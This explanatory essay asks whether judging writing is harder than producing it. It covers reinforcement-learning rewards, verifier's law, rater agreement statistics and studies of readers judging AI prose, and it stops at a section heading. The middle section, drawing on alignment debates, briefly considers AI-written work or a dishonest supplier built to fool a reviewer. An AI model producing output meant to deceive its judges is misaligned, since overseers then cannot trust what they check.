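# Generating and judging writing whose quality depends on its audience

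## What do generating and verifying mean for a piece of writing?

In artificial intelligence research, generation means producing a candidate solution to a problem, and verification means assessing an existing one. For many problems, verification is much easier. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by confirming that each row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A programmer may spend a week writing code that tests can check in seconds. Much of the training of modern language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, like those behind ChatGPT) depends on this difference, because a quick, reliable check lets a model learn from its own attempts.

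It is less clear that the difference exists for writing. A joke is good if people laugh. Stories, speeches and advertisements also owe much of their quality, perhaps all of it, to how people respond to them, and the response can vary between groups. For example, a speech that delights one party's conference may repel the other's. Audience-dependent quality is quality that consists in how a given group of people responds to a text. The generator is the person or model that produces the text, and the verifier, or judge, is the person, model or procedure that assesses the finished text. Theorists dispute whether verifying is easier than generating in general, but for a piece of writing, even defining verification takes some work.

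### Why training needs a check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, some procedure gives each attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model answered each question 16 times, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, without any human-written examples of reasoning.

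That training used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Marking that many is feasible with a rule but not with a panel of readers.

DeepSeek's researchers name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is difficult to construct. For such tasks, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy argues more generally in *Verifiability* that when no automated process can reward an attempt, a model has to improve by imitation or through skills that may carry over from other tasks. He lists creative work among the areas that lag. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress on checkable tasks and describes creative writing as notoriously hard to evaluate.

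### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the claim a name. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
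3. Scalability: the check can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, where a cruder check would only pass or fail them.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers have set for it. He also observes that it would be hard for a test without the first four properties to become popular, and I think this weakens the argument more than he acknowledges.

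If nearly all the well-known tests are of checkable tasks, their results can't show how well AI does on other tasks. Results like DeepSeek's support the law as a claim about how easy it is to train AI on a task, but there is less support for it as a prediction that uncheckable tasks will stay unsolved.

A sudoku fully has four of the five properties and falls short only on continuous reward, since a grid is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many examples to fix this, so that a model that solves 60 puzzles in 100 scores higher than one that solves 50.

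If an advertiser defines a good headline as one that gets clicks, click rates rank headlines objectively and on a continuous scale, which the sudoku lacks. But measuring those rates precisely enough takes many viewers. If 2% of viewers click on one headline and 2.2% on another, the usual sample-size formula gives about 80,000 viewers per headline for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is slow for anyone without a large site. The candidates also have to share the available viewers, so testing 16 of them would take about 1.3 million views, and with far fewer, noise would hide the difference. The ranking also depends on defining quality as clicks, and an advertiser who cares about sales or reputation may not accept that the most-clicked headline was the best.

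A short story is harder still to verify. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so one reader would need over five hours to read the 16 attempts that DeepSeek's procedure makes at a single question. More readers would finish sooner, but their tastes would differ. Liu argues in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* that readers don't all share a hidden rubric, since the traits people want from fiction often conflict. Liu had trouble judging even one sample of a model's fiction that OpenAI's chief executive shared in 2025, because it was metafiction, a genre Liu had read little of and mostly disliked.

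Without an objective truth, low noise is also hard to define. A check is noisy relative to some real quality, and until someone specifies whose response counts, there is no such quality for readers' scores to measure. Readers can still score a piece out of ten, which nominally gives a continuous reward, but one reader's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

### Four meanings of "verifying" a text

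People use the word for at least four activities. Take a charity's letter asking for donations.

A reader can check a piece of writing for errors of fact and grammar. This is the kind of verification most like checking a sudoku, though Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. A fundraising letter can pass all of these checks and still raise no money.

An editor can also read the letter and give her own verdict. She is reporting what she thinks, so her verdict can hardly be wrong unless she is careless or makes a slip. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as this kind of error, a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true judgement.

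Predicting how donors will respond is different, because a forecast is a claim about other people and can be false no matter how good the editor's taste is.

Finally, the charity can post the letter to a random sample of donors and count the money it raises. This measurement requires no taste, and a letter that nobody in the office likes may raise the most. Karpathy accordingly lists the time people spend watching videos as verifiable, along with mathematics and code.

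These activities overlap in practice. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare different answers a model gave to other people's requests, and asked them to infer what each user had wanted. Their verdicts therefore served as forecasts of what the users would prefer, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the contractors might misread a user's intent. Only measurement shows audience-dependent quality directly, but it is possible only after the text has reached real people, and it covers only the outcome that somebody chose to count.

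### Cost, delay, noise and disagreement

Judging can be hard for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Fact-checking a long biography is expensive, but a publisher with enough money can pay for it. Delay is harder to remedy. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Finding out whether a book will still have readers in 20 years involves the same kind of delay. Delay can hold back training even when the task isn't subjective. DeepSeek reports that long evaluation times kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering.

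Noise and disagreement are easier to confuse, because both show up as conflicting verdicts. Noise is what happens when the same judge gives the same text a different verdict on another day. With disagreement, the judges are steady and attentive and simply want different things. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the two with a model from psychology and survey research. Let Y_ijt be the mark that judge i gives text j on occasion t. Then

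Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + ε_ijt

Here μ_j is the true value of the text, β_j is error due to the text's own difficulty or ambiguity, ρ_i is a lasting tendency of the judge, such as marking harshly, and ε_ijt is random error on a particular occasion, from causes such as fatigue or distraction. If the same judge marks the text repeatedly, ε averages out. With many judges, ρ tends to average out too, provided they aren't all biased in the same direction.

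All this assumes that each text has one true value. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true value differ between judges. Averaging then gives the panel's mean taste, which may not match any individual judge's. They tried the framework on judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, so how the components would divide for fiction is still unknown.

A small experiment with AI judges quantifies the distinction. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess or compare texts, with no special training for the job. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two of them, both small, older-generation OpenAI models, which of two answers was better. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own most frequent verdict. Some of this inconsistency probably came from the order of the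 two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between trials. Repetition corrects for it fairly well, since a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability on average. But the two judges agreed with each other on only 76% of pairs, and more repetition would do little to change that. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, and only three of the 29 tasks were writing tasks, so we can infer little about literature from these figures.

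Raw agreement flatters judges, since two people who toss coins between two texts will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high. If chance agreement was one half, kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. For Yagubyan's two judges, kappa was 0.51. Kappa does not show why raters disagree, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cautions against treating low agreement as evidence of poor data, because the task may be ambiguous or the raters may have different preferences.

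### From preferences to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, which a pairwise preference does not directly provide. Developers collect preferences anyway because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The standard method therefore assumes that judging is easier than producing, at least when judging means comparing two answers.

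A reward model is trained on human judgements, such as comparisons between texts, to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), test cases provide feedback on code, and a reward model provides it for creative writing. A scalar reward model outputs one number per text, without reasons, while a generative reward model gives its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares each open-ended answer with a fixed reference answer.

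The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each text has a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability, and equal scores give one half. To train a scalar reward model, developers compute the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l) for each comparison in which a person preferred text w to text l, then adjust the model to minimize the average loss.

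Suppose a reward model gives story A a score of 2 and story B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that readers will prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. If a reader prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the reader prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same results because only the difference between scores matters, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

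That 73% can arise in two ways. Every reader might waver and choose A 73% of the time, or 73% of readers might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. If each reader judges the pair only once, the data and the fitted scores look alike in both cases. But a publisher would do well to print both stories if readers have fixed, opposing preferences, and has little reason to if every reader wavers.

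The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), real preferences violate this. Disagreement among readers can cause a violation even when each reader is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majority preferences.

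## Why might judging be harder than producing?

AI developers often plan on the assumption that judging is easier than producing. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI researching alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), defends this assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that football fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, and that shoppers who couldn't build a phone can tell which of two is nicer to hold. He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

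That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would still agree on 62.5% of them. Correcting for this chance agreement would put kappa at about 0.39, which is still clearly better than chance, for about a hundredth of the effort.

Leike allows some exceptions to the claim that judging is easier than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and people who buy nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory. So the dispute is partly about whether a story's quality is easy to judge, like a phone's, or hard to judge, like a supplement's.

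### P versus NP and the halting program

Computer scientists have a formal version of the question. Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, describes P as the tasks for which a computer can efficiently find a solution, and NP as the tasks for which it can efficiently check a given solution. Most computer scientists believe that some tasks in NP are outside P, though nobody has proved it. Wigderson's example of the difference is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over three centuries to prove. He estimates that a simple program could check a fully formal version of the proof in one second. The blog post *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006) describes the broader intuition that creating something good takes much more effort than appreciating it.

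P versus NP can't show that checking is easy in general. NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently, and under the conjecture that P ≠ NP, some of these problems are hard to solve.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts that checking is usually easy, gives an example where checking is harder than producing. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

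Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a customer doesn't need to decide every case. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need very precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but he can ask the supplier to make it taller. He can also send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

Wentworth answered that this is less promising if the supplier may be trying to fool the customer. A dishonest supplier looks for programs that seem fine but aren't, and the customer won't know to send those back. Wentworth thinks the difficulty comes from having to be right about every possible input. For example, secure software has to withstand every attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Christiano responded that checking a specific accusation is much easier than searching for flaws. Once someone points out a flaw in the code,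 others can usually confirm it quickly.

Other participants objected that the halting example leaves out the proof. For problems in NP, the checker receives evidence along with the answer. If the supplier also has to prove that the program halts, the customer can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Checking then can't be harder than finding, because anyone with a fast way to find proofs could ignore the supplied one and run the search again.

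In learning theory, either producing or evaluating can be the harder task. A computer can learn to generate samples like those from a data source, or to calculate how probable a given sample is. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a case, found by Kearns and colleagues, where learning to generate is feasible and learning to evaluate is not, and constructs a case where the reverse is true. By analogy, a program might write convincing imitations of Dickens without being able to calculate how likely Dickens was to write a given paragraph. These results concern probability rather than quality, so we can learn little from them about good writing, but they count against a general rule that one task is harder than the other.

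### What carries over to writing

A supplied proof makes checking a program manageable, but this doesn't help much with fiction, because a story comes with no proof that it is good. An author can explain why the ending works, but a reader who was unmoved by it has no reason to change her report of how she felt.

Christiano's point about specific accusations partly applies to writing. If an editor says that a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter nine, the author can confirm it in a minute, but this doesn't show whether readers will mind.

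Hidden defects matter less for stories than for most things people buy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he wouldn't notice when buying them. A refrigerator, for example, can waste electricity for years without its owner realising. But if a story's quality is the response it gets, a defect that changes nobody's response doesn't make the story worse.

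A text can fool a judge who stands in for its readers. One comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that choosing AI-written research because it looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

Publishers sometimes need to be right about every reader too. Suppose a company wants an advertisement that offends nobody. If it shows the advertisement to 300 people and none of them objects, the true rate of offence could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 10,000 offended people in a campaign that reaches a million. But the average response can be good even if some readers respond badly, so this can't explain why average quality is hard to know.

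The check is also hard to specify. Wentworth says he couldn't write down a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches those values exactly. A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem, because nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, that would solve it. "Write a story that these readers will love" has the same problem until somebody decides which readers and which response to count. The check is then well defined, and the remaining question is how much work it takes.

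### How many readers it takes

Suppose the quality of a piece of writing is a population's average response to it. An author can produce a draft alone, but to learn its quality she has to find out how other people respond. This is a reason to think judging writing is harder than producing it, and the more readers she needs, the stronger the reason is.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for comparisons. Let p be the share of readers who prefer the second of two drafts, and let δ = p − 0.5 be the margin. The author wants a test with 5% significance and 80% power. That is, if readers were evenly split, she would wrongly declare a winner 5% of the time, and if the margin is really δ, she would detect it 80% of the time. She needs about

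n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

readers. To see why, note that the share she observes among n readers varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To declare a winner at 5% significance, she needs an observed share at least 1.96 standard deviations from one half. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. So δ = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

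The last column below assumes two versions of a 5,000-word story, at 20 minutes each.

| True split between drafts | Readers needed | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 784 | 523 hours |
| 60:40 | 196 | 131 hours |
| 70:30 | 49 | 33 hours |
| 80:20 | 22 | 15 hours |

An author who writes 500 words an hour would finish one draft in 10 hours, so confirming a 55:45 preference would take over 50 times as long as writing the draft. Headlines take much less time to judge. If each reader needs five seconds to compare two headlines, 784 readers would take about 65 minutes in total.

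These figures are a best case. Lee calculates that detecting a 55:45 split at 90% power requires 1,051 readers. The formula also counts only readers who have a preference, so if a third of readers have none, the author has to recruit 1,176 people to get 784 useful answers.

The estimate that 784 readers are needed to detect a 55:45 split also assumes that their judgements are independent. This assumption would fail if a publisher tested a novel on a single online book club whose members influence each other. If the correlation between any two members' verdicts is 0.001, Lee's correction raises the requirement to about 3,600 readers. At a correlation of 0.01, no number of members would provide as much information as 100 independent readers, so the publisher could never detect the split with the intended power. The problem may be small when the judges are strangers, since Lee found almost no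 correlation between judgements of the same prompt on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models.

Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 judgements each, and found that judgements split 60:40 or closer for six of them. The median split was about 82:18, which takes only 26 judgements to detect at 90% power. But these pairs were of different models, and I expect judgements of two drafts by the same author to split more evenly.

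Researchers often collect too few judgements to detect small differences between models. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items. For machine translation, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates that detecting a difference of one point on a scale from 1 to 100 takes at least 10,000 judgements, even from what it calls a perfect annotator.

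### How much certainty does a writer need?

An author choosing between two drafts doesn't need the 5% significance that a researcher may need to publish a claim about them. If 55% of all readers prefer one draft and 45% prefer the other, a majority vote of 25 readers picks the more popular one about 69% of the time, and a vote of 101 readers does so about 84% of the time. A wrong pick also does little harm, since 45% of readers prefer that draft.

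Large differences between drafts matter more than small ones, and an author needs few readers to detect them. As in the sandpile reply, the author can set aside the close calls and look for a draft that is clearly better. A comment quoted in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* distinguishes "recognition is not trivial" from "recognition is as hard as generation". The reader calculation supports the first claim for any text with a large audience, but it supports the second only when the differences are small, reading takes a long time and the author demands near certainty.

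The sandpile reply gets weaker as a writer improves, because the remaining gains may all be small, though they can still add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if readers prefer each of ten successive revisions to the version before it by 55:45, about 88% of them would prefer the last version to the original. But confirming any one of those steps would take 784 readers. An author who relied on one reader to decide whether to accept each revision would make the right choice only 55% of the time.

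### First readings, later readings and outsiders

A reader who compares two drafts of a mystery already knows the murderer when she starts the second, so her second reading is a poor guide to what a new reader would feel. Having half the readers start with each draft prevents either draft from gaining an overall advantage, but it doesn't make the second readings a better guide.

The author can avoid this by showing each reader only one draft, though then she can't ask which draft they prefer. She could instead ask whether they liked the one they read and compare the two groups. To distinguish a draft that 55% of readers like from one that 50% like, she would need about 1,560 readers per draft, again at 5% significance and 80% power.

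A reader's judgment also depends on what else they have read. Nostalgebraist's *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes bad taste as the use of easy techniques that impress undemanding audiences and that more discerning people tire of once they are overused. Its example from AI writing is the sentence that denies one thing in order to assert another, which works well in moderation. A reader may like one such sentence but may hate it after a month of similar prose. Testing each text separately on fresh readers would miss this. If the author cares whether the book lasts, it also takes a long time to find out.

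Neither the writer nor the judge knows the answers to these questions, but it is easier to finish a draft without them than to say how good the draft is.

Judges also have less choice about what they work on. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that someone who generates can stay within the range they understand, while someone who verifies may have to handle many kinds of strange inputs. A crime novelist can stick to crime novels for readers she knows well, but the editor of a general magazine gets crime, metafiction and poetry in the same week. She isn't part of the audience for some of it, so her own reaction is weak evidence of how that audience will react.

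Recruiting specialists to judge the text doesn't necessarily fix this, because they may know the genre but have a stake in the result. Liu worries that when the text comes from an AI, people who work with language models have an incentive to want it to be good, while many writers would strongly prefer that machines didn't take over their work.

### One success and reliable success

The argument so far unfairly compares writing a draft of unknown quality with finding out how good it is. Anyone can write a speech, but few people can write a good one whenever asked.

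Suppose that one manuscript in 100 becomes a hit, for reasons nobody can foresee. If 100 writers each submit one, there is a 63% chance of at least one hit. A writer who gets a hit may be no better than the other 99 at recognising the next one. So people can produce successes they couldn't have identified in advance. That doesn't make producing successes easy, since each writer in this example has a 99% chance of failing.

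A fairer comparison would hold the writer and the editor to the same standard. For example, we could ask a writer to produce a hit in nine attempts out of ten, and ask an editor to pick manuscripts of which nine in ten become hits. Simple accuracy would be the wrong standard for the editor, because if only 1% of manuscripts become hits, she could be right 99% of the time by calling everything a flop. Under the shared standard, the difficulty of sampling readers is no longer evidence that judging is harder, because the writer also needs to know what readers like and then has to write it.

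One could go further and argue that a writer who succeeds on purpose must have some model of her audience, and that she could use the same model to judge. This argument has considerable merit. A novelist judges a paragraph every time she rereads and changes it, so judging is a large part of writing. If nobody could judge prose, revising would be no better than making random changes, and it would be hard to explain how anyone writes well deliberately.

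But the model may cover only the kind of thing she writes. A thriller writer may know exactly when her readers get bored and have no idea whether a sonnet is any good. Her knowledge may also consist of habits that she can't apply to other people's work. And the audience may do some of the judging. A comedian who tries 200 jokes in small clubs and keeps the 20 that get the most laughs will end up with a good set, even if he couldn't have predicted which 20 those would be. His success is deliberate, but it depends on the audience's judgment. The objection therefore still allows a narrower claim, that judging arbitrary texts for a given audience can be harder than producing good texts of the kind one usually writes.

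The argument that judging is easier than producing is strongest when the audience is one person. A parent may need an hour to invent a bedtime story, but the child knows immediately whether she liked it. Wigderson, who admits to "pushing our luck a bit", speculates that the pleasure of reading a novel may come from an evaluation that is "highly individual, but certainly efficient". If so, each reader can judge a novel for herself far more easily than she could write it. No one has to survey other readers, and she doesn't have to explain her verdict.

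A reader is an authority only on responses she has had. She may be wrong about whether she will still like a book next year, or after reading 50 others like it. She also has no special authority on how other readers will respond. If 60% of the audience prefers one of two drafts and 40% prefers the other, a randomly chosen member who answers honestly has a 60% chance of naming the more popular draft. If the split is 90:10, the chance is 90%, so an editor can learn more from one reader when the audience largely agrees.

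## How far do readers agree about good writing?

How much readers agree depends a great deal on who they are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured agreement within two groups shown the same short passages: 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and 516 college-educated readers from the US and UK with no special training.

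The MFA writers also supplied the human passages. Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami, for $75 with no time limit. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

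For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of texts. They bought the author's books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, excluding from the training any passages that the human writers were imitating. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human imitations of the same author, making another 90 pairs.

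Three MFA writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written it, and no writer judged their own work. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in the other the one closer to the original author's style. The tasks produced 10,920 judgements, half from each.

### What the two groups preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. Here the ratio is the odds that readers chose an AI passage divided by the odds that they chose a human one, so a ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI.

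An odds ratio of 0.13 is easy to misread as eight to one against. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, they choose the human passage with probability 1 − p, so

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds against the AI passage are therefore √8 to 1, or a little under 3 to 1, and p is about 27%. The table gives the writing quality results in both forms, along with kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

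| AI passages | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompting alone | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

When the models were only prompted, trained and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the same passages. They disagreed most about GPT-4o, whose passages won 19% of comparisons among trained readers and 62% among general readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o with trained readers, at 43%, and about as well with general readers, at 60%.

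After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained readers' preference was modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%. Their preference was much stronger on style. They picked the fine-tuned passages as closer to the original author 74% of the time, up from 29% for the prompted passages. Results also varied by author. With both groups pooled, readers preferred the fine-tuned passage in about 49% of quality comparisons for Kazuo Ishiguro and 92% for the memoirist Cheryl Strayed.

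Some of the original split probably came from habits of AI prose that trained readers disliked and general readers didn't mind. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers least liked the prompted passages that the program rated most AI-like, while general readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect, so most of what trained readers objected to is still unidentified.

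### Costs and limits

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The study's writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the median cost of the AI text was 99.7% lower. This comparison leaves out the labour of turning the raw output into a publishable book.

Judging was expensive compared with generating the text. Trained readers earned $7.50 per quality comparison, and each author with a fine-tuned model required nine comparisons, because three readers judged each of three pairs. Judging four short passages therefore cost $67.50, not much less than the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of text.

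The passages were too short to test plot or pacing. The human writers were also imitating other people's writing, which may not be what they do best, and readers might respond differently if they knew that a machine had written the text. Trained readers may prefer newer models' writing even without fine-tuning, or may be put off by new habits in it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. With that many readers, the majority preference is clear, but 46% did not share it.

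### Agreement within each group

Kappa was much higher among trained readers than among general readers, for both prompted and fine-tuned passages. If each judgement counts as a vote for the AI or for the human, the kappas imply that two trained readers given the same pair agreed about 77% of the time with prompted passages and 84% with fine-tuned ones. The implied figures for two general readers are about 55% and 63%.

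Two general readers who compared the same prompted pair agreed only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, which is plausible, but careless reading could have the same effect. Their time check excluded only people who spent less than 30 seconds, although two 450-word passages take over three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But they also required a written explanation for every choice and looked for explanations that were generic, off topic or written by AI. Without repeat judgements by the same reader, the data can't be used to separate noise from real differences in taste.

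The trained readers may have agreed because they noticed real strengths and weaknesses that other people missed, or because they had learned the same conventions in similar workshops. A shared dislike of AI prose can't be the whole explanation, because they agreed at least as well once the AI passages had become hard to detect. But the kappa of 0.67 is based on only 30 fine-tuned passages, each used in three pairs.

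### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement limits how well any judge can predict a reader's choice. Suppose that in every pair 70% of readers prefer one text and 30% prefer the other. A judge has to name the text that a randomly drawn reader will prefer, without knowing who the reader is. If the judge names the more popular text with probability q, the chance of a match is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

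If 70% of readers prefer one of two texts, a judge matches a randomly chosen reader most often when it always names the more popular text (q = 1). It then agrees with the majority every time, but with the reader only 70% of the time on average. No judge can do better, however good its taste and however much it knows about the audience. A second reader drawn at random would match the first only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

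An excellent judge can therefore get a score that looks mediocre. If a judge picks the majority's choice in a share m of pairs, it matches individual readers at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4m. A judge that matches individual readers 66% of the time therefore picks the majority's choice in 90% of pairs. We can't tell much from an AI judge's accuracy until we know the highest accuracy possible with the readers it was tested on.

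Researchers can test the judge against a majority vote instead, but a small panel's majority often differs from the wider audience's. When the audience splits 70:30, the vote of three readers matches its preference 78% of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem wrong on 22% of pairs. With 19 readers, the vote matches about 97% of the time.

Real pairs don't all split the same way, but the rate at which two readers agree still puts bounds on the ceiling. If a share p of readers prefers one text, two random readers agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the ceiling for the pair is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Let A be the average rate of agreement over all pairs. Then

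A ≤ average ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at its lowest when every pair either splits readers evenly or has them unanimous, and at its highest when all pairs split equally. Applied to the agreement rates above, this gives the following ranges for the best possible judge of writing quality:

| AI passages | Predicting an MFA-trained reader | Predicting a general reader |
|---|---|---|
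| Prompting alone | 77–86% | 55–66% |
| Fine-tuned | 84–91% | 63–75% |

A judge that predicted 65% of general readers' choices between prompted and human passages would be close to the best possible, but one that predicted 65% of trained readers' choices could still improve a lot.

### Panels of experts

Psychologists who study creativity have long relied on expert agreement. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed measuring the creativity of a poem or a collage by asking several people who know the field to rate it independently, without giving them criteria. Her consensual assessment technique uses the judges' agreement in place of an explicit definition of creativity. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, places it at the opposite end of the spectrum from standardised creativity tests. Amabile found that experienced writers who ranked work this way largely agreed.

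Her results depended on choosing suitable judges, whom she defined as "those familiar with the domain" (quoted in Jeffries, 2015). Later work supports this restriction, at least for poems. When 13 experts rated stories, personal narratives and poems by American eighth-graders, they agreed very closely. But when 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems, the non-experts were inconsistent with one another and didn't match the experts. The gap was smaller for short stories, where the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71. Cseh and Jeffries write in *A scattered CAT* that the technique now has a reputation as a "gold standard", but that its reliability varies with choices of procedure.

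Strong agreement on these panels can coexist with frequent disagreement between individual experts, because averaging many judges cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. If r is the reliability of one judge's ratings, the average of k such judges has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a panel's average rating from r, the average correlation between pairs of raters. When r is 0.4, the average rating of a 13-person panel has a reliability of about 0.90. An editor who hires one expert gets a rating with a reliability of 0.4.

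In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by language models, on a 100-point rubric (a written list of criteria). Park and Han measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the essays rather than from differences between readers or noise. They report it for one reader and for a panel.

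| Score | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Creativity of content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 20 readers like these to judge creativity of content as reliably as three judged the total, and about 46 to judge natural phrasing that reliably.

Readers often agree more on a total score than on the 16 criteria that make it up, because their errors on the criteria partly cancel. Some criteria were also easy to agree on, such as spelling and related conventions, for which every reader gave the AI essays full marks. That criterion and the one for appropriate formality supplied 44.7% of the AI essays' 18-point lead over the students' essays. The students had the highest average, or tied for it, on creativity and natural phrasing. The totals alone would therefore overstate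 how reliably readers prefer the AI essays.

These estimates are rough because they come from only three readers and six student essays. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI, and they guessed whether each essay was by a student or AI while scoring it. Their scores may partly reflect what they expected of each.

### Seeing what other people chose

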